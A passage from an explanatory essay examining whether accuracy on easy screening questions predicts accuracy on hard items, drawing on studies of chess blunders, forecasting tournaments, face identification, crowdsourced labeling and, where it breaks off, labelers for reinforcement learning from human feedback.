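|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | 2.8% | 0.4% | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 6.3% | 1.0% | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 13.5% | 2.3% | 11.2 |
| 0.9 | 37.5% | 8.3% | 29.2 |

On these curves, the tournament players make about 85% fewer errors than the online players at a difficulty of 0.3, and 78% fewer at 0.9. Their proportional advantage is nearly as large in the harder positions, and the gap in error rates, measured in percentage points, is twelve times as large.

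The formula is another version of the Rasch model. The odds of a safe move are *c*(1 − *d*)/*d*, so the logarithm of *c* is the group's ability and the logarithm of *d*/(1 − *d*) is the position's difficulty. With only one number per group and one per position, the formula reproduces the shape of both curves quite well, as we'd expect if the same ability mattered in easy and hard positions.

Part of the gap between the two groups reflects time limits rather than skill. The online analysis concentrated on games in which each player had three minutes for all their moves, while tournament players normally have far longer. Comparing players of different ratings within each set of games gives better evidence, because those players faced more similar conditions.

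The positions are also easier than a difficulty of 0.9 might suggest. Online players still chose a safe move more than 60% of the time, whereas few raters get a very hard item right except by luck. The results are therefore strongest for items that are risky but that most players can get right.

### Strong players in dangerous positions

Strong players blundered more often in difficult positions than weaker players did in easier ones. Players rated 2700 blundered more often at a difficulty of 0.9 than players rated 1200 did at 0.3. The first group appear to be tournament players and the second online players, whose ratings come from different pools, so we shouldn't read much into the exact numbers. But the pattern also held among online players alone. Of those rated 1200 to 1800, even the lowest-rated did better at a given difficulty than the highest-rated did when the difficulty was 0.2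 higher, although a player rated 1800 would almost always beat one rated 1200.

Extra time didn't make up for difficulty either. Players rated 1200 with five to eight seconds left blundered less often at a difficulty of 0.4 than players rated 1800 with 42 to 58 seconds left did at 0.8. Extra time reduced errors by a larger proportion for stronger players, but by a smaller proportion in more dangerous positions.

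Players who spent longer on a move were also more likely to blunder, even in the same position with the same amount of time left. Anderson and colleagues take this as a sign that the player didn't know what to do. A rater who takes a long time over an item might therefore be uncertain rather than careful.

The researchers then tested how well they could predict individual blunders. They took 600,000 online decisions, half of them blunders, so that guessing would be right 50% of the time. Predictions based on features of the position were right 75% of the time, compared with 55% for predictions based on the two players' ratings. Adding the ratings to the position features did not make the predictions more accurate.

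Skill still matters, even though a single decision depends heavily on the position and on luck. A small advantage on each move adds up over a game, just as medical cases that correlate only weakly with each other can together make a useful test. Anderson and colleagues held the exact position fixed, using 25 positions with more than 500 blunders each, and found that a player's rating alone predicted blunders with 62% accuracy.

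People can also judge to some extent where others will go wrong. In an online quiz, 720 participants saw pairs of positions and tried to pick the one in which the player had blundered. They were right 69% of the time, compared with 79% for the researchers' model. So a requester might be able to identify many of the items that raters are likely to get wrong, even without knowing how to answer them.

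### Positions in which stronger players err more often

Some endgame positions occurred thousands of times in the online games, so Anderson and colleagues could compare players of different ratings in exactly the same position. Stronger players blundered less in many of these positions, as we would expect. But in several of the most common positions, rating made almost no difference, and in several others, which the researchers call skill-anomalous, stronger players blundered more often.

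In each example, the player to move had a forced win, and the worst possible result was a draw. The stronger players had nothing to gain by giving up the win, so they were not doing it as part of a longer plan.

Anderson and colleagues do not explain these positions. Stronger players may have learned a rule that usually works but fails here. Selection is another possible explanation. Strong opponents often resign lost endgames unless they hope to win on time, so the strong players who still had to play out such a position might have been unusually short of time. The comparison held the position fixed but did not control for the time players had left, so it can't rule this out.

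Whatever the cause, these positions are real examples of negative discrimination. They show that a ranking can be right on average but wrong for particular items, which conflicts with the assumption in Shah and colleagues' labeling model that a better worker is at least as accurate on every question.

A few skill-anomalous positions do little harm to an overall ranking. Suppose a strong player errs 10% of the time and a weak one 20% on 90 positions, and these rates are reversed on ten others. The strong player's overall error rate is 11% and the weak player's is 19%. Their order would reverse only if skill-anomalous positions made up more than half the total. A wrong ranking is more likely when the hard items all resemble one another, because a single misleading rule could then affect most of them.

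Anderson and colleagues could find these positions only because they had the correct answers and thousands of attempts at each one. Raters usually see a hard item once, and a requester who doesn't know the answer can't tell whether the item is one of the exceptions.

### Test batteries and rated puzzles

*A psychometric analysis of chess expertise* (van der Maas and Wagenmakers, 2005) introduced the Amsterdam Chess Test, which measures players' skill without having them play games. At a Dutch tournament in 1998, 259 players took the test. They had 30 seconds per position to find the best move. They also predicted the moves of a real game, recalled positions, answered questions about chess knowledge and filled in a questionnaire about motivation.

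In *Science of Chess*, the cognitive scientist bjbalas (2024) describes two factor analyses of the results. The researchers found one factor when they analyzed the main tasks and four when they divided those tasks into smaller parts. The first of the four was mainly tactics and positional play, and the second was mainly memory. This is consistent with a broad chess ability alongside narrower ones, although some of the extra factors could have come from differences in difficulty between the parts, an effect Ferguson demonstrated. Scores on the test also correlated with players' Elo ratings over a ten-year period, some parts much more strongly than others.

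ChessBase's *elo meter the test that calculates your elo* describes an online test that estimates a player's rating from the same best-move problems. The test uses an item response model in which problems differ in difficulty and discrimination. The players' ability varied widely, with ratings from 1169 to 2629.

These overall results don't show whether the players who did best on the easy problems also did best on the hard ones. But *Amsterdam Chess Test (ACT) data* gives every player's answers to 40 problems, 20 on tactics, 10 on positional play and 10 on endgames. A researcher could split each type of problem into an easy half and a hard half, then correlate players' scores on the two halves. Splitting within each type would avoid mistaking a difference in content for an effect of difficulty.

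The type of position seems to matter. In *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (2022), players at three skill levels chose moves in tactical situations, which depend on short-term calculation, and strategic ones, which require long-term planning. The weaker players were more vulnerable in tactical situations, especially under time pressure. A test made only of strategic positions might therefore understate the gap between the same players in tactical ones.

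Puzzles provide much more data. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) explains that the website Lichess treats a puzzle as an opponent that wins whenever the solver fails, so puzzles get ratings as players do. *Predicting Chess Puzzle Difficulty with Transformers* (2024) describes 4.2 million puzzles with an average rating of 1516 and a standard deviation of 543. Under the Elo formula, a player has a 50% chance of solving a puzzle with the same rating and a 9% chance of solving one rated 400 points higher.

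*Discovering High-Quality Chess Puzzles with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an even larger record from Chess.com, with more than 1.5 billion puzzle attempts by about 3.1 million users in a year. The site normally chose puzzles within 200 points of the user's puzzle rating. If the Elo formula holds, users had between a 24% and a 76% chance of solving each one. Puzzles matched this way measure ability much better than a test that nearly everyone passes.

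The same policy makes the data less useful for comparing accuracy on easy and hard items. Weak players see mostly low-rated puzzles and strong players mostly high-rated ones, so few people attempt both kinds at about the same time. The rating system links the two groups through players and puzzles in between, but this works only if everyone fits on one scale. A neat ranking of players and puzzles isn't enough to show that they do.

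capibarazul's informal analysis, *How does Lichess Puzzle Storm relates to Blitz/Bullet rating*, found a correlation of about 0.86 between scores in a timed puzzle contest and ratings in fast games. The sample included only people who had tried the contest more than 50 times, and speed helps in both activities. The players may also have differed much more in ability than raters who have passed a screening test. By Thorndike's formula, the correlation would be about 0.65 in a group with half the spread of scores.

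### Why chess may be a favourable case

Chess players have unusually good conditions for learning. The rules never change, a game can be over in minutes, and the result is clear. Afterwards, an engine can show players most of their serious mistakes. Many people play thousands of games, so they can find out which of their habits work in difficult positions as well as in easy ones.

Raters often have none of this. A rater who compares two long AI-written reports may never learn which was better, and the next pair may be about a different subject.

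Hard and easy chess positions also have more in common than many hard and easy rating tasks do. Harder puzzles tend to require more moves, but the solver still looks for good moves under the same rules. A rater who can spot a rude chatbot reply, however, may know nothing about the chemistry in a reply that is harder to judge. Skill in chess may therefore carry over to hard items better than skill in rating does.

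### A rating is not a score on easy positions

An Elo rating comes from whole games, which contain both easy and hard positions, so it already reflects how well a player handles difficulty, unlike a score on a test of only easy gold questions. Anderson and colleagues therefore showed that a broad measure of skill predicts average accuracy at every difficulty, but they did not test whether a player's accuracy in easy positions predicts that player's accuracy in hard ones.

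Their fitted curves let us estimate how long an easy test would have to be to separate players as reliably as a hard one. Suppose a typical online player and a typical tournament player each face 20 independent positions with a difficulty of 0.3. The tournament player makes fewer blunders only 40% of the time, and they tie 55% of the time. With 20 positions at 0.9, the tournament player makes fewer blunders about 98% of the time. It would take roughly 270 of the easier positions to separate them as reliably.

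A closer test would be to score players on individual moves. Regan and Biswas, in *Psychometric Modeling of Decision Making Via Game Play*, developed a model that rates players by the moves they choose instead of their results, and compared it with the models used in mental testing. A researcher could use this approach to rate each player separately on easy and hard positions, then correlate the two ratings. This would require many games per player, since a typical tournament player blunders only about once in 230 positions with a difficulty of 0.3.

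## Do people picked by tests do better at forecasting and face identification?

A score summarizes past performance, so to measure how much an organization gains by choosing people on it, researchers have to identify the high scorers, give everyone new work, and compare the results. They have done something close to this in forecasting and face identification.

### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a US government agency, began sponsoring a four-year series of forecasting tournaments. According to *Developing expert political judgment* (2016), five university-based teams competed to submit the most accurate daily probabilities on political and economic questions. The winner was the Good Judgment Project, whose members included the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks*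 (2026) reports that the project had more than 9,000 participants and 600 questions.

Forecasters earned Brier scores, which are better when they are lower. On a yes-or-no question, someone who gave probability *p* to the outcome that occurred scored

2(1 − *p*)².

The worst possible score is 2, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.5. At the end of each year, the project put the 2% of forecasters with the best scores in elite teams of "superforecasters" (Bo, Budescu and colleagues, 2017, *An IRT forecasting model*).

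Bo and colleagues studied 241 of the most active participants, 91 of them superforecasters. The superforecasters had an average score of 0.22, compared with 0.38 for the others (lower is better). Someone who always gave the outcome that occurred a 67% chance would score 0.22, and someone who always gave it a 56% chance would score 0.38. The comparison makes selection look more effective than it is, because it includes forecasts that were used to choose the superforecasters.

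A fairer test compares scores from the first three years with scores in the fourth, when the questions were new. Among the 130 people still taking part, the correlation was about 0.61, so we should expect people who stood out early to keep about 60% of their lead, measured in standard deviations.

The true figure for all participants could be higher or lower. Superforecasters made up 38% of the 241, and including so many of them widens the spread of scores and raises the correlation. But the ordinary forecasters were unusually committed and may have been more alike than participants in general, which would lower it. Some of the superforecasters' later advantage may also have come from working in elite teams.

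The very best forecasters were harder to identify. Bo and colleagues divided the questions into four periods and compared the top 20, 30, 40 and 50 forecasters in each. Smaller groups had less overlap in membership from one period to another. Part of this difference is expected by chance, since two random groups of 20 out of 241 people would share about 8% of their members, and two groups of 50 about 21%.

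The fourth-year result mainly concerns how forecasters ranked on questions similar in content, and presumably in difficulty, to those used to select them. The Good Judgment Project could test people on the work itself, which a requester with only easy gold questions cannot do.

### Adjusting scores for difficulty and timing

Participants chose which questions to answer and when, so their raw scores aren't directly comparable. A perfect forecaster who answers only close questions, where the more likely outcome has a 60% chance, and says 60% each time can expect a Brier score of 0.48. A much worse forecaster who says 80% about events that are 95% likely can expect a better score, 0.14. Waiting to answer also improves scores, because most questions get easier as the deadline approaches.

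A simple remedy is to standardize scores within each question, so that people get credit for beating the crowd. Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues, in *Item Response Models of Probability Judgments*, went further by adapting item response theory to probabilities. They took the probability each person had given to the outcome that occurred and converted it to a scale on which 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 16% becomes −1. For a forecast made *t* days before the question closes, their model is

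converted forecast = *b*₀ + (*b*₁ − *b*₀)exp(−*b*₂*t*) + discrimination × ability + error.

The question's easiness is *b*₁ on the last day and approaches *b*₀ far in advance, and *b*₂ sets how quickly it changes. A bad forecast therefore lowers a forecaster's estimated ability less if they made it early or if nearly everyone got the question wrong.

The researchers estimated some people's ability from only ten forecasts each and compared these estimates with ones from 66 of their other forecasts. The average correlation was 0.48 for raw Brier scores, 0.59 for standardized ones and 0.73 for the model. This shows that the model's estimates are more stable, but it is weaker evidence that they identify better forecasters, because each method's estimates were compared only with other estimates from the same method.

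Bo and colleagues compared how well the methods predicted fourth-year Brier scores. Past Brier scores accounted for 37% of the variation, while the ability estimates from Merkle and colleagues' model accounted for only 7%. One likely reason is that this model penalizes confident mistakes much less than the Brier score does, so different kinds of forecaster do well on each.

Bo's team built a model that fits the Brier score better. It estimates ability from the sum, over all the questions a person answered, of

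discrimination × (1 − score),

with scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Questions on which skill makes little difference therefore count for little. These estimates accounted for 39% of the variation in fourth-year scores, barely more than past Brier scores did. But the 241 forecasters had answered nearly all the same questions, so there was less need for adjustment than usual.

Adjustment made more difference in a 2018 tournament, where volunteers chose freely among 188 questions. In *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021) predicted people's later accuracy from their results on the first 80 questions, their test scores and background information. When the results were simply standardized, these predictors explained 34% of the differences between people in later accuracy. Adjusting the results for timing as well raised this to 41%, and using an item response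 model raised it to 57%. In a separate check on later questions, though, the item response model did not do significantly better than the simpler adjustment for difficulty and timing.

These ability estimates only compare judges with one another. Merkle and colleagues point out that their model can identify the best judge without showing whether that judge's forecasts are good.

### Surprising questions

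A forecasting question looks hard when most people gave a low probability to what actually happened, but that low probability was sometimes correct. If ten events each have a 10% chance, one of them will happen on average. A forecaster who correctly said 10% for each will score 1.62 on the one that happens, and more skill would not have improved that score.

This may be why skill matters less on surprising questions. Bo and colleagues' model fitted 22 of their 157 questions poorly. Those 22 had an average discrimination of 0.3, compared with 2.29 for the full set, and included 13 of the 32 questions in which the status quo changed but only 7 of the 120 in which it didn't. In Merkle's data, questions with outcomes that two experts rated as more surprising also tended to have lower discrimination, although the correlation was only −0.26.

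Better forecasters may even have done worse than weaker ones on some questions, as stronger players did on the skill-anomalous positions in chess. Bo and colleagues could not have detected this, because their model requires discrimination to be positive.

Better forecasters thus seem to stay better on new questions of ordinary difficulty, but their advantage shrinks on the most surprising ones. The same may not be true of other hard items. A skilled rater could find a subtle error from the proof itself, but perhaps nobody had the information needed to foresee a coup.

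### Can a short test replace a track record?

Forecasters need time to build a track record. In a newsletter post called *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, a participant in the Good Judgment Project estimates that it takes around 100 questions to distinguish skill from luck, and that the project needed nine months to do so. The Forecasting Research Institute has therefore tried to predict forecasting skill with tests that have known answers.

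*Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (Merkle, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) analyzed two rounds of this work. In the first, 170 people recruited on Facebook made 15 forecasts and took about 103 minutes of tests, including number series, visual puzzles and probability problems. One test checked for denominator neglect, the tendency to treat nine chances in 100 as better than one in ten because nine is larger than one. In the second round, 1,194 people took the same tests and made 36 forecasts.

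People with higher combined test scores tended to make smaller forecasting errors, with a correlation of −0.71 in the first round and about −0.67 in the second. The second correlation hardly changed when the researchers scored the new participants with a model fitted only to the first group. A 17-minute selection of the tests still gave a correlation of −0.61 in the first round.

These correlations are much stronger than the one in the 2018 tournament, where intake tests, questionnaires and background information together explained only 14% of the differences between forecasters, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.37. Range restriction could be one reason, since people who volunteer for months of geopolitical forecasting are probably more alike in reasoning ability. But by Thorndike's formula, it would explain the whole gap only if the volunteers' scores had less than half the spread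 of those in the institute's study. The institute's battery also included more tests. Careless participants may also have rushed through both the tests and the forecasts, which would strengthen the correlation without showing much about differences among careful people.

Like easy gold, most of the tests distinguished better among people of low ability than among people of high ability. The tests still predicted who would forecast better, even though their content differed from forecasting. However, the forecasts were about figures that change over time, on topics laypeople could understand, so the results don't show whether the same tests would predict accuracy on questions that require expert knowledge of a country or a weapon.

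Past performance is a better guide than the tests once enough questions have resolved. In the 2018 tournament, 20 questions were enough. At first this was mostly because of how many forecasts people had made, which predicted their later accuracy better than their estimated ability did until about 40 questions had resolved. This may be because the best forecasters often updated their views.

The institute's finished test combines both approaches by adding real forecasting questions to the cognitive tasks. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, the paper that presents it, reports in its abstract that the one-hour test explains 75% of the variance in accuracy, or a correlation of about 0.87. The newsletter post gives a lower figure of just over 60% for the test, and about 40% for the cognitive tasks alone. It adds that the forecasting questions take a month or more to resolve, so an organization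 can't get the full score in an hour.

According to the paper, the top 20% of test takers forecast about as accurately as established superforecasters. But only two-thirds of superforecasters scored above the 75th percentile, so an organization that admitted only the top quarter would have turned away a third of them.

### From standard face tests to passport photographs

Research on face identification is more relevant to the problem of easy gold items, because the screening tests and the later work both involve recognizing unfamiliar faces, and the later work is harder.

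Balsdon, Summersby and colleagues (2018), in *Improving face identification with specialist teams*, tested 114 students in Sydney twice, a week apart. In the first session the students took two standard tests. In the Glasgow Face Matching Test, people judge whether each of 40 pairs of photographs shows the same person. The photographs in each matching pair were taken on the same day in similar lighting. In the Cambridge Face Memory Test, people memorize six faces and then try to pick them out from groups of three. The students also rated their own ability in a 20-item questionnaire.

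In both sessions, participants did a version of a task from the Australian Passport Office. For each of 80 applications, they compared the applicant's photograph with four that face recognition software had picked as similar. In half the cases, one of the four was a photograph of the applicant taken, on average, almost ten years earlier. In an earlier study, experienced passport officers made errors on half of their decisions in this task, and officers did no better on average than students.

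Students' accuracy on the passport task in the second session correlated at 0.46 with the matching test, 0.41 with the memory test and about 0.4 with their ratings of their own ability. The best predictor was their accuracy on the passport task a week earlier, at 0.60, even though that session used different faces.

The passport task is a noisy measure. If we assume its reliability is 0.60, correcting for its noise raises its correlation with the matching test from 0.46 to 0.59. The matching test has a reported reliability of 0.91, so also correcting for its noise raises the correlation only to about 0.62. The passport task therefore seems to require something the easier test doesn't measure, such as the ability to recognize a face after ten years of aging. Balsdon and colleagues also concluded that neither standard test was difficult enough to distinguish well among the best performers.

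### Selecting people or combining their judgments

To measure the gain from selection, the researchers averaged each student's scores from the first session and picked the students whose averages were at least one standard deviation above the mean. A week later, these students got 77.9% right on the passport task, compared with 70.5% for the whole group. Balsdon and colleagues call this gain modest, but the selected students made about a quarter fewer errors than the whole group. Many of them still scored below the whole group's average.

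The gain from the standard tests alone was probably smaller, because the average also included the first session's passport task. High scorers tended to do better on the harder task, but they were still wrong 22% of the time.

Specialist units do better than this. The London Metropolitan Police has a team of "super-recognisers", people who are exceptionally good at recognizing faces. Balsdon and colleagues cite two studies in which such specialists outperformed students by 10% and 15%. In a third, a specialist group at the Australian Passport Office outperformed students and unselected officers by 20% on a simulation of its daily work.

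These studies provide good evidence that some teams perform very well on realistic tasks, but they don't show that selection by standard tests is the reason. The organizations left no scientific record of how they recruited, trained or motivated their specialists, and people who believe they are good with faces may seek out such jobs. As in medicine, these group differences also don't show how individual specialists rank.

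Averaging several people's judgments helped more than selection did. The researchers measured accuracy with the area under the curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy. Individual students averaged 0.873. Averaging the ratings of three randomly chosen students raised this to 0.941, and using three students who had scored at least one standard deviation above the mean raised it to 0.963. An organization can therefore benefit from doing both, although averaging three judgments takes three times as much work.

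Averaging can help because individual students were already well above chance and some of their mistakes canceled out. It would help raters like Ana, Ben and Carla much less on hard items. The students' mistakes did overlap somewhat. Three students together reached 0.941, but they should have reached about 0.976 if their errors had been independent and their ratings normally distributed. The benefit of averaging leveled off at about eight people.

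## What do gold questions predict in crowdsourced labeling?

Requesters often assume that people who start a job well will continue to do it well. Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2017), in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, found good evidence for this in nine million annotations from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. In one job, workers wrote and answered seven questions about each of two photographs per task, and an answer counted as correct if at least two of three other workers accepted it.

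The researchers used each worker's average accuracy on the first five tasks to predict that worker's accuracy on the last tenth of their tasks. The predictions were off by 3.4 percentage points on average. Predicting the overall average of 87.8% for everyone was off by 6.9 points, so using workers' early accuracy cut the error by about half. But five tasks contain about 70 questions and answers, many more than a 20-question screening test.

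The early and late tasks were also of the same kind, and the photographs were chosen at random, so the late tasks were no harder on average. Few items can have been very hard, because the researchers' own verdicts matched the majority's on 98.2% of the 1,000 descriptions and answers they checked. Hata and colleagues therefore showed that accuracy is stable over time, not that it carries over from easy items to hard ones. Their prediction also covers only people who completed at least 200 tasks, which excludes anyone who struggled and left early. At most 128 of the 2,179 people who did this job completed that many.

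In a separate experiment, the same team varied the pass mark. Workers judged whether descriptions fitted photographs, and had to get either 70% or 96% of their last 30 gold questions right. The gold questions were deliberately obvious, such as "a very tall sailboat" next to a picture of a woman in a white dress. Workers averaged between 93% and 95% on them under either pass mark. But of the 267 workers who could see their score and had a pass mark of 96%, 200 stopped working after they fell below it.

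A strict pass mark thus changed who stayed but not how well they worked. Many of those who left may have been unlucky, because the higher mark allowed only one mistake in 30 questions. Someone who gets 95% of such questions right would fail about 45% of the time.

### Differences that appear only on harder items

*How Many Workers to Ask?* gives some idea of what an easy test can miss. It analyzes 250,000 answers by 3,000 workers to 2,700 multiple-choice items on Microsoft's internal crowdsourcing platform. The researchers sorted workers into nine equal groups by overall error rate, and items into nine equal groups by how often workers got them wrong. The table shows how many percentage points higher a worker group's error rate was than the best group's.

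| Items | Second-best group | Fourth-best group | Middle group | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest ninth | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Middle ninth | 4 | 8 | 12 | 36 |
| Hardest ninth | 19 | 27 | 29 | 50 |

The four best groups were equally accurate on the easiest items, to the nearest percentage point. On the hardest items, the fourth group's error rate was 27 percentage points higher than the first group's. A test made up of only the easiest items would almost certainly not have distinguished these groups.

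The table probably exaggerates the gaps on hard items, because the researchers formed the groups from the same answers they compared. The average worker gave about 83 answers, perhaps nine of them to the hardest items. Someone who guessed well on those nine was more likely to be placed in a good group, and the same lucky guesses made that group look skilled. The researchers also treated the most common answer as correct, so a worker who correctly disagreed with the majority was marked wrong.

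The researchers used this pattern to design an algorithm that collects answers to an item one at a time. The longer the item stays unsettled, the harder it probably is, and the more weight the algorithm gives to workers with good records. This worked better in simulations than giving each worker a fixed weight. But the simulated records came from the nine groups, which reflect accuracy on hard items as well as easy ones. Real records usually come from gold questions. If those are too easy to show which workers are best, the algorithm will give extra weight to the wrong workers.

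### Easy and hard tests for the same hard job

Morinaga, Saito and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Effectiveness of Inter-Microtask Qualification Tests in Crowdsourcing*, compared an easy screening test with a hard one. Workers on Mechanical Turk labeled pictures of cattle from farm cameras. In the easy job, they said whether a balloon-like birth membrane was visible behind a cow. In the hard job, they said whether one cow was mounting another and, if not, chose among four descriptions of how many cows were in view and how much of them was hidden.

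Each job had its own test. Workers needed 8 out of 10 to pass the easy test and 5 out of 7 to pass the hard one. Other groups either took no test or held Amazon's general "Masters" badge for certified workers.

| Screening | Accuracy on the easy job | Accuracy on the hard job |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% | 64.5% |
| Easy test | 93.2% | 71.7% |
| Hard test | 96.4% | 76.1% |
| Masters badge | 94.4% | 52.8% |

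On the hard job, workers who had passed the easy test were 7.2 points more accurate than unscreened workers, about 60% of the gain from the hard test. An easy test can therefore help screen workers for hard jobs, at least when both involve similar pictures. Even the best group still got almost a quarter of the hard labels wrong.

Morinaga and colleagues suggest that the tests may measure diligence rather than skill at a particular task, which would explain why the hard test was better even for the easy job. Someone who answers at random has about a 5% chance of passing the easy test and a 0.5% chance of passing the hard one, so the hard test is much better at keeping out people who don't try.

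The experiment was small, with 17 to 40 workers per group on the hard job. The 17 who had passed the easy test supplied about 190 labels each on average, so one or two prolific workers could have moved the result considerably. People who failed a test never did the job, so some of the gain may have come from workers' willingness to take a test and return later, whatever they scored. The Masters result is a warning against trusting accuracy on easy work, because badge holders did better than workers who had passed the easy test when the job was easy, but far worse when it was hard. However, these groups were also small and may not have contained the same people in both jobs.

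The percentages are for labels that the researchers combined from three workers, so they don't show each worker's accuracy. Neither Morinaga and colleagues, Hata's team, nor the Microsoft researchers reported the correlation between individual workers' gold scores and their accuracy on separately verified hard items. That correlation would be the labeling counterpart of the 0.46 that Balsdon and colleagues found between a standard face test and the passport task.

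Accuracy can also vary widely among workers who pass a qualification test. *Microtask crowdsourcing for disease mention annotation in PubMed abstracts* (2014) describes a job in which workers marked disease names in medical abstracts. Of the 346 people who took the qualification test, 145 passed and did some work. Their F scores averaged 0.76, with a standard deviation of 0.13. An F score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a worker's markings that are correct with the share of disease names the worker found. Many workers did only a few abstracts, so part of this spread is luck. Among those who did at least 100, the standard deviation was still 0.08.

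### When hard items need more effort

Some items are hard only because they take a lot of work. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* describes a job in which workers drew a box around every face in a photograph. The job had 140 photographs, ten for each number of faces from 1 to 14. The score for each face was the area where the worker's box overlapped the correct one, divided by the total area the two boxes covered, and a missed face scored zero.

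All the workers came from a pool that had already qualified for drawing boxes, but their accuracy still fell as the number of faces in a photograph rose. They also spent less time on each face. Marking the fourteenth face takes no more knowledge than marking the first, so the workers were probably taking less care. Face size may also explain part of the decline, because workers did worse on small faces and faces in crowded photographs are likely to be smaller.

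Of the remedies the researchers tried, only "visible gold" helped. These gold questions show workers their mistakes immediately after they answer, and they raised the average score from 73.7% under the ordinary arrangement to 75.5%. The average was 69.1% when workers were paid by the number of faces, and no more than 71.7% when crowded photographs were split into smaller tasks. An improved version of visible gold, which displayed a running score, paid bonuses for good work and blocked people who failed repeatedly, reached 79.3%. Most of the further gain came from the most crowded photographs, as we would expect if the workers had been able to do better all along. But some workers left when they encountered the checks, so the gain may partly reflect who remained.

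Visible gold at the start of the job raised average quality as much as visible gold throughout, but quality then declined as workers continued, while regular checks kept it steady. The decline seems to conflict with the stability that Hata and colleagues found, possibly because Hata's team concentrated on people who had chosen to do at least 100 tasks, while many of the workers drawing boxes did only a few. A screening test can't guarantee that someone will keep trying on long and tedious items.

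### When hard items need knowledge

Feedback about carelessness won't help someone who doesn't understand the words in an item. Yang, Tar and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting Annotation Difficulty to Improve Task Routing and Model Performance*, studied crowd workers who marked descriptions of participants, treatments and outcomes in the abstracts of clinical trials. They counted a sentence as difficult if the workers' markings differed a lot from those of medical experts, or from those of an AI model if there were no expert markings. Difficult sentences usually had complicated structures and a lot of jargon.

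The researchers then trained a model to predict difficulty from the text alone. Its predictions correlated with measured difficulty at 0.55 to 0.62, which is good enough for choosing items to send to experts. They hired five people with advanced medical training to mark treatments again in the 1,000 abstracts that seemed hardest and in another 1,000 chosen at random. The whole exercise cost $3,000.

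To measure the benefit, they trained an AI model to find treatments in new abstracts and scored it against expert markings. Trained on crowd markings of about 5,000 abstracts, the model had an F score of 65.3 out of 100. Replacing the crowd's markings with the experts' on 1,000 random abstracts raised the score to 68.3, and replacing them on the 1,000 hardest raised it to 70.3. Expert markings of the 600 hardest abstracts raised the score about as much as expert markings of 1,000 random ones.

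These scores are only indirect evidence of the labelers' accuracy, because they measure models trained on the labels. Still, the experts' advantage seems to have been larger on hard items. A model trained only on the hardest thousand abstracts scored 8.3 points higher with expert markings than with crowd markings, compared with 6.5 points for the random thousand. The crowd also seems to have missed treatments more often than it marked the wrong words. The model trained on all the crowd's markings found 54% of what the experts had marked, and 82% of what it marked was right. Yang and colleagues suspect that the workers lacked the medical knowledge to recognize the rest. Gold questions built from plain sentences would seldom reveal this lack of knowledge.

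In *Obtaining High-Quality Label by Distinguishing between Easy and Hard Items in Crowdsourcing*, Wang, Guo and colleagues also recommend sending hard items to specialists. They argue that identifying hard items is more practical than finding the knowledgeable workers in a crowd, because workers are often anonymous and may never come back. If nine workers each have a 16% chance of mislabeling an item with two possible labels, and their errors are independent, a majority vote will be wrong less than 1% of the time. If each has a 45% chance, the vote will be wrong 38% of the time, and the requester should send the item to a specialist instead.

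In one method, workers label a small random sample of the items. Each item's estimated difficulty is the share of workers who disagree with the majority, and a model learns to predict that share for the remaining items. An item that misleads nearly all workers will look easy, because they will agree on the wrong label. Yang's results give some reason to worry about this, since agreement among workers correlated at only about 0.3 with sentence difficulty.

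When hard items are reliably routed to specialists, the requester only needs the screening test to identify people who are good enough for the easy items, and easy gold questions are well suited to that. The requester still has to choose the specialists, but can use qualifications such as medical training instead of gold scores.

### Qualifying people on the hard work itself

A requester can also let people try the hard work and have experts judge the results. *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol* (Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues, 2021) tested this in a randomized trial. The goal was to collect multiple-choice questions about short texts that people could answer but AI models would find difficult. One group of workers only wrote questions. Another did a tutorial and three trial rounds. After each round, experts graded at least four questions per worker, sent feedback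 and kept the top 80% of workers. In a third group, the best-rated workers took over the grading after the first round.

The researchers compared people with RoBERTa, a language model, on questions that all the human checkers answered the same way. The model's accuracy was 7.0 points below people's on questions from the untrained group, 9.7 points below on questions from the group graded by fellow workers, and 13.9 points below on questions from the group graded by experts. Grading by fellow workers also cost more, at $5.00 per finished question, compared with $4.23 for expert grading, including the experts' time.

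This is good evidence that expert judgment is worth paying for when the work is difficult, but weaker evidence about screening. The workers also received training and feedback, and the trial can't separate those effects from the effect of selection. The workers also wrote questions rather than labeling items, and the questions were hard only for the model, since people got about 99% of them right.

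### When a pass says little about the worker

A worker's score on gold questions can represent the rest of their work only if they treat gold questions like any others. *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2020) showed that workers who pool information can often recognize the gold questions in a job, because there are relatively few of them. In the paper's experiment, workers with this information spent more time on the gold questions but didn't neglect the others, and the overall quality of their work rose.

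That is reassuring about effort, but it makes the scores harder to interpret. If someone gets 95% of the gold questions they recognize right and 85% of everything else, the requester will see only the 95%. A worker who can recognize gold questions may also outrank a better worker who can't.

AI tools can cause a similar problem. Gold questions that nearly every attentive person answers correctly are often easy for an AI model too, as Liu and colleagues found with their reward model. If a worker passes a test by copying a model's answers, the score measures the model's accuracy on easy items and can't be used to predict how the worker would do alone on hard ones.

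If the worker keeps using the tool, the labels on hard items will be as accurate as the tool, which might be better or worse than the worker's own judgment. The requester can't tell which from easy gold questions. Checking whether workers agree may not help either, because workers who use the same tool will tend to make the same mistakes. A majority vote among three such workers could then be no more accurate than one worker's label.

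## Are labelers for reinforcement learning from human feedback screened for hard comparisons?

Developers train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which labelers compare two or more outputs from an AI model and choose the one they prefer. Developers then train a reward model to predict these choices, and train the chatbot to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Some comparisons are easy, such as between a polite answer and a rude one. Others are hard because identifying the better output takes rare skill or long checking.

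If the reward model gives two outputs the scores *a* and *b*, it predicts that a labeler will prefer the first with probability

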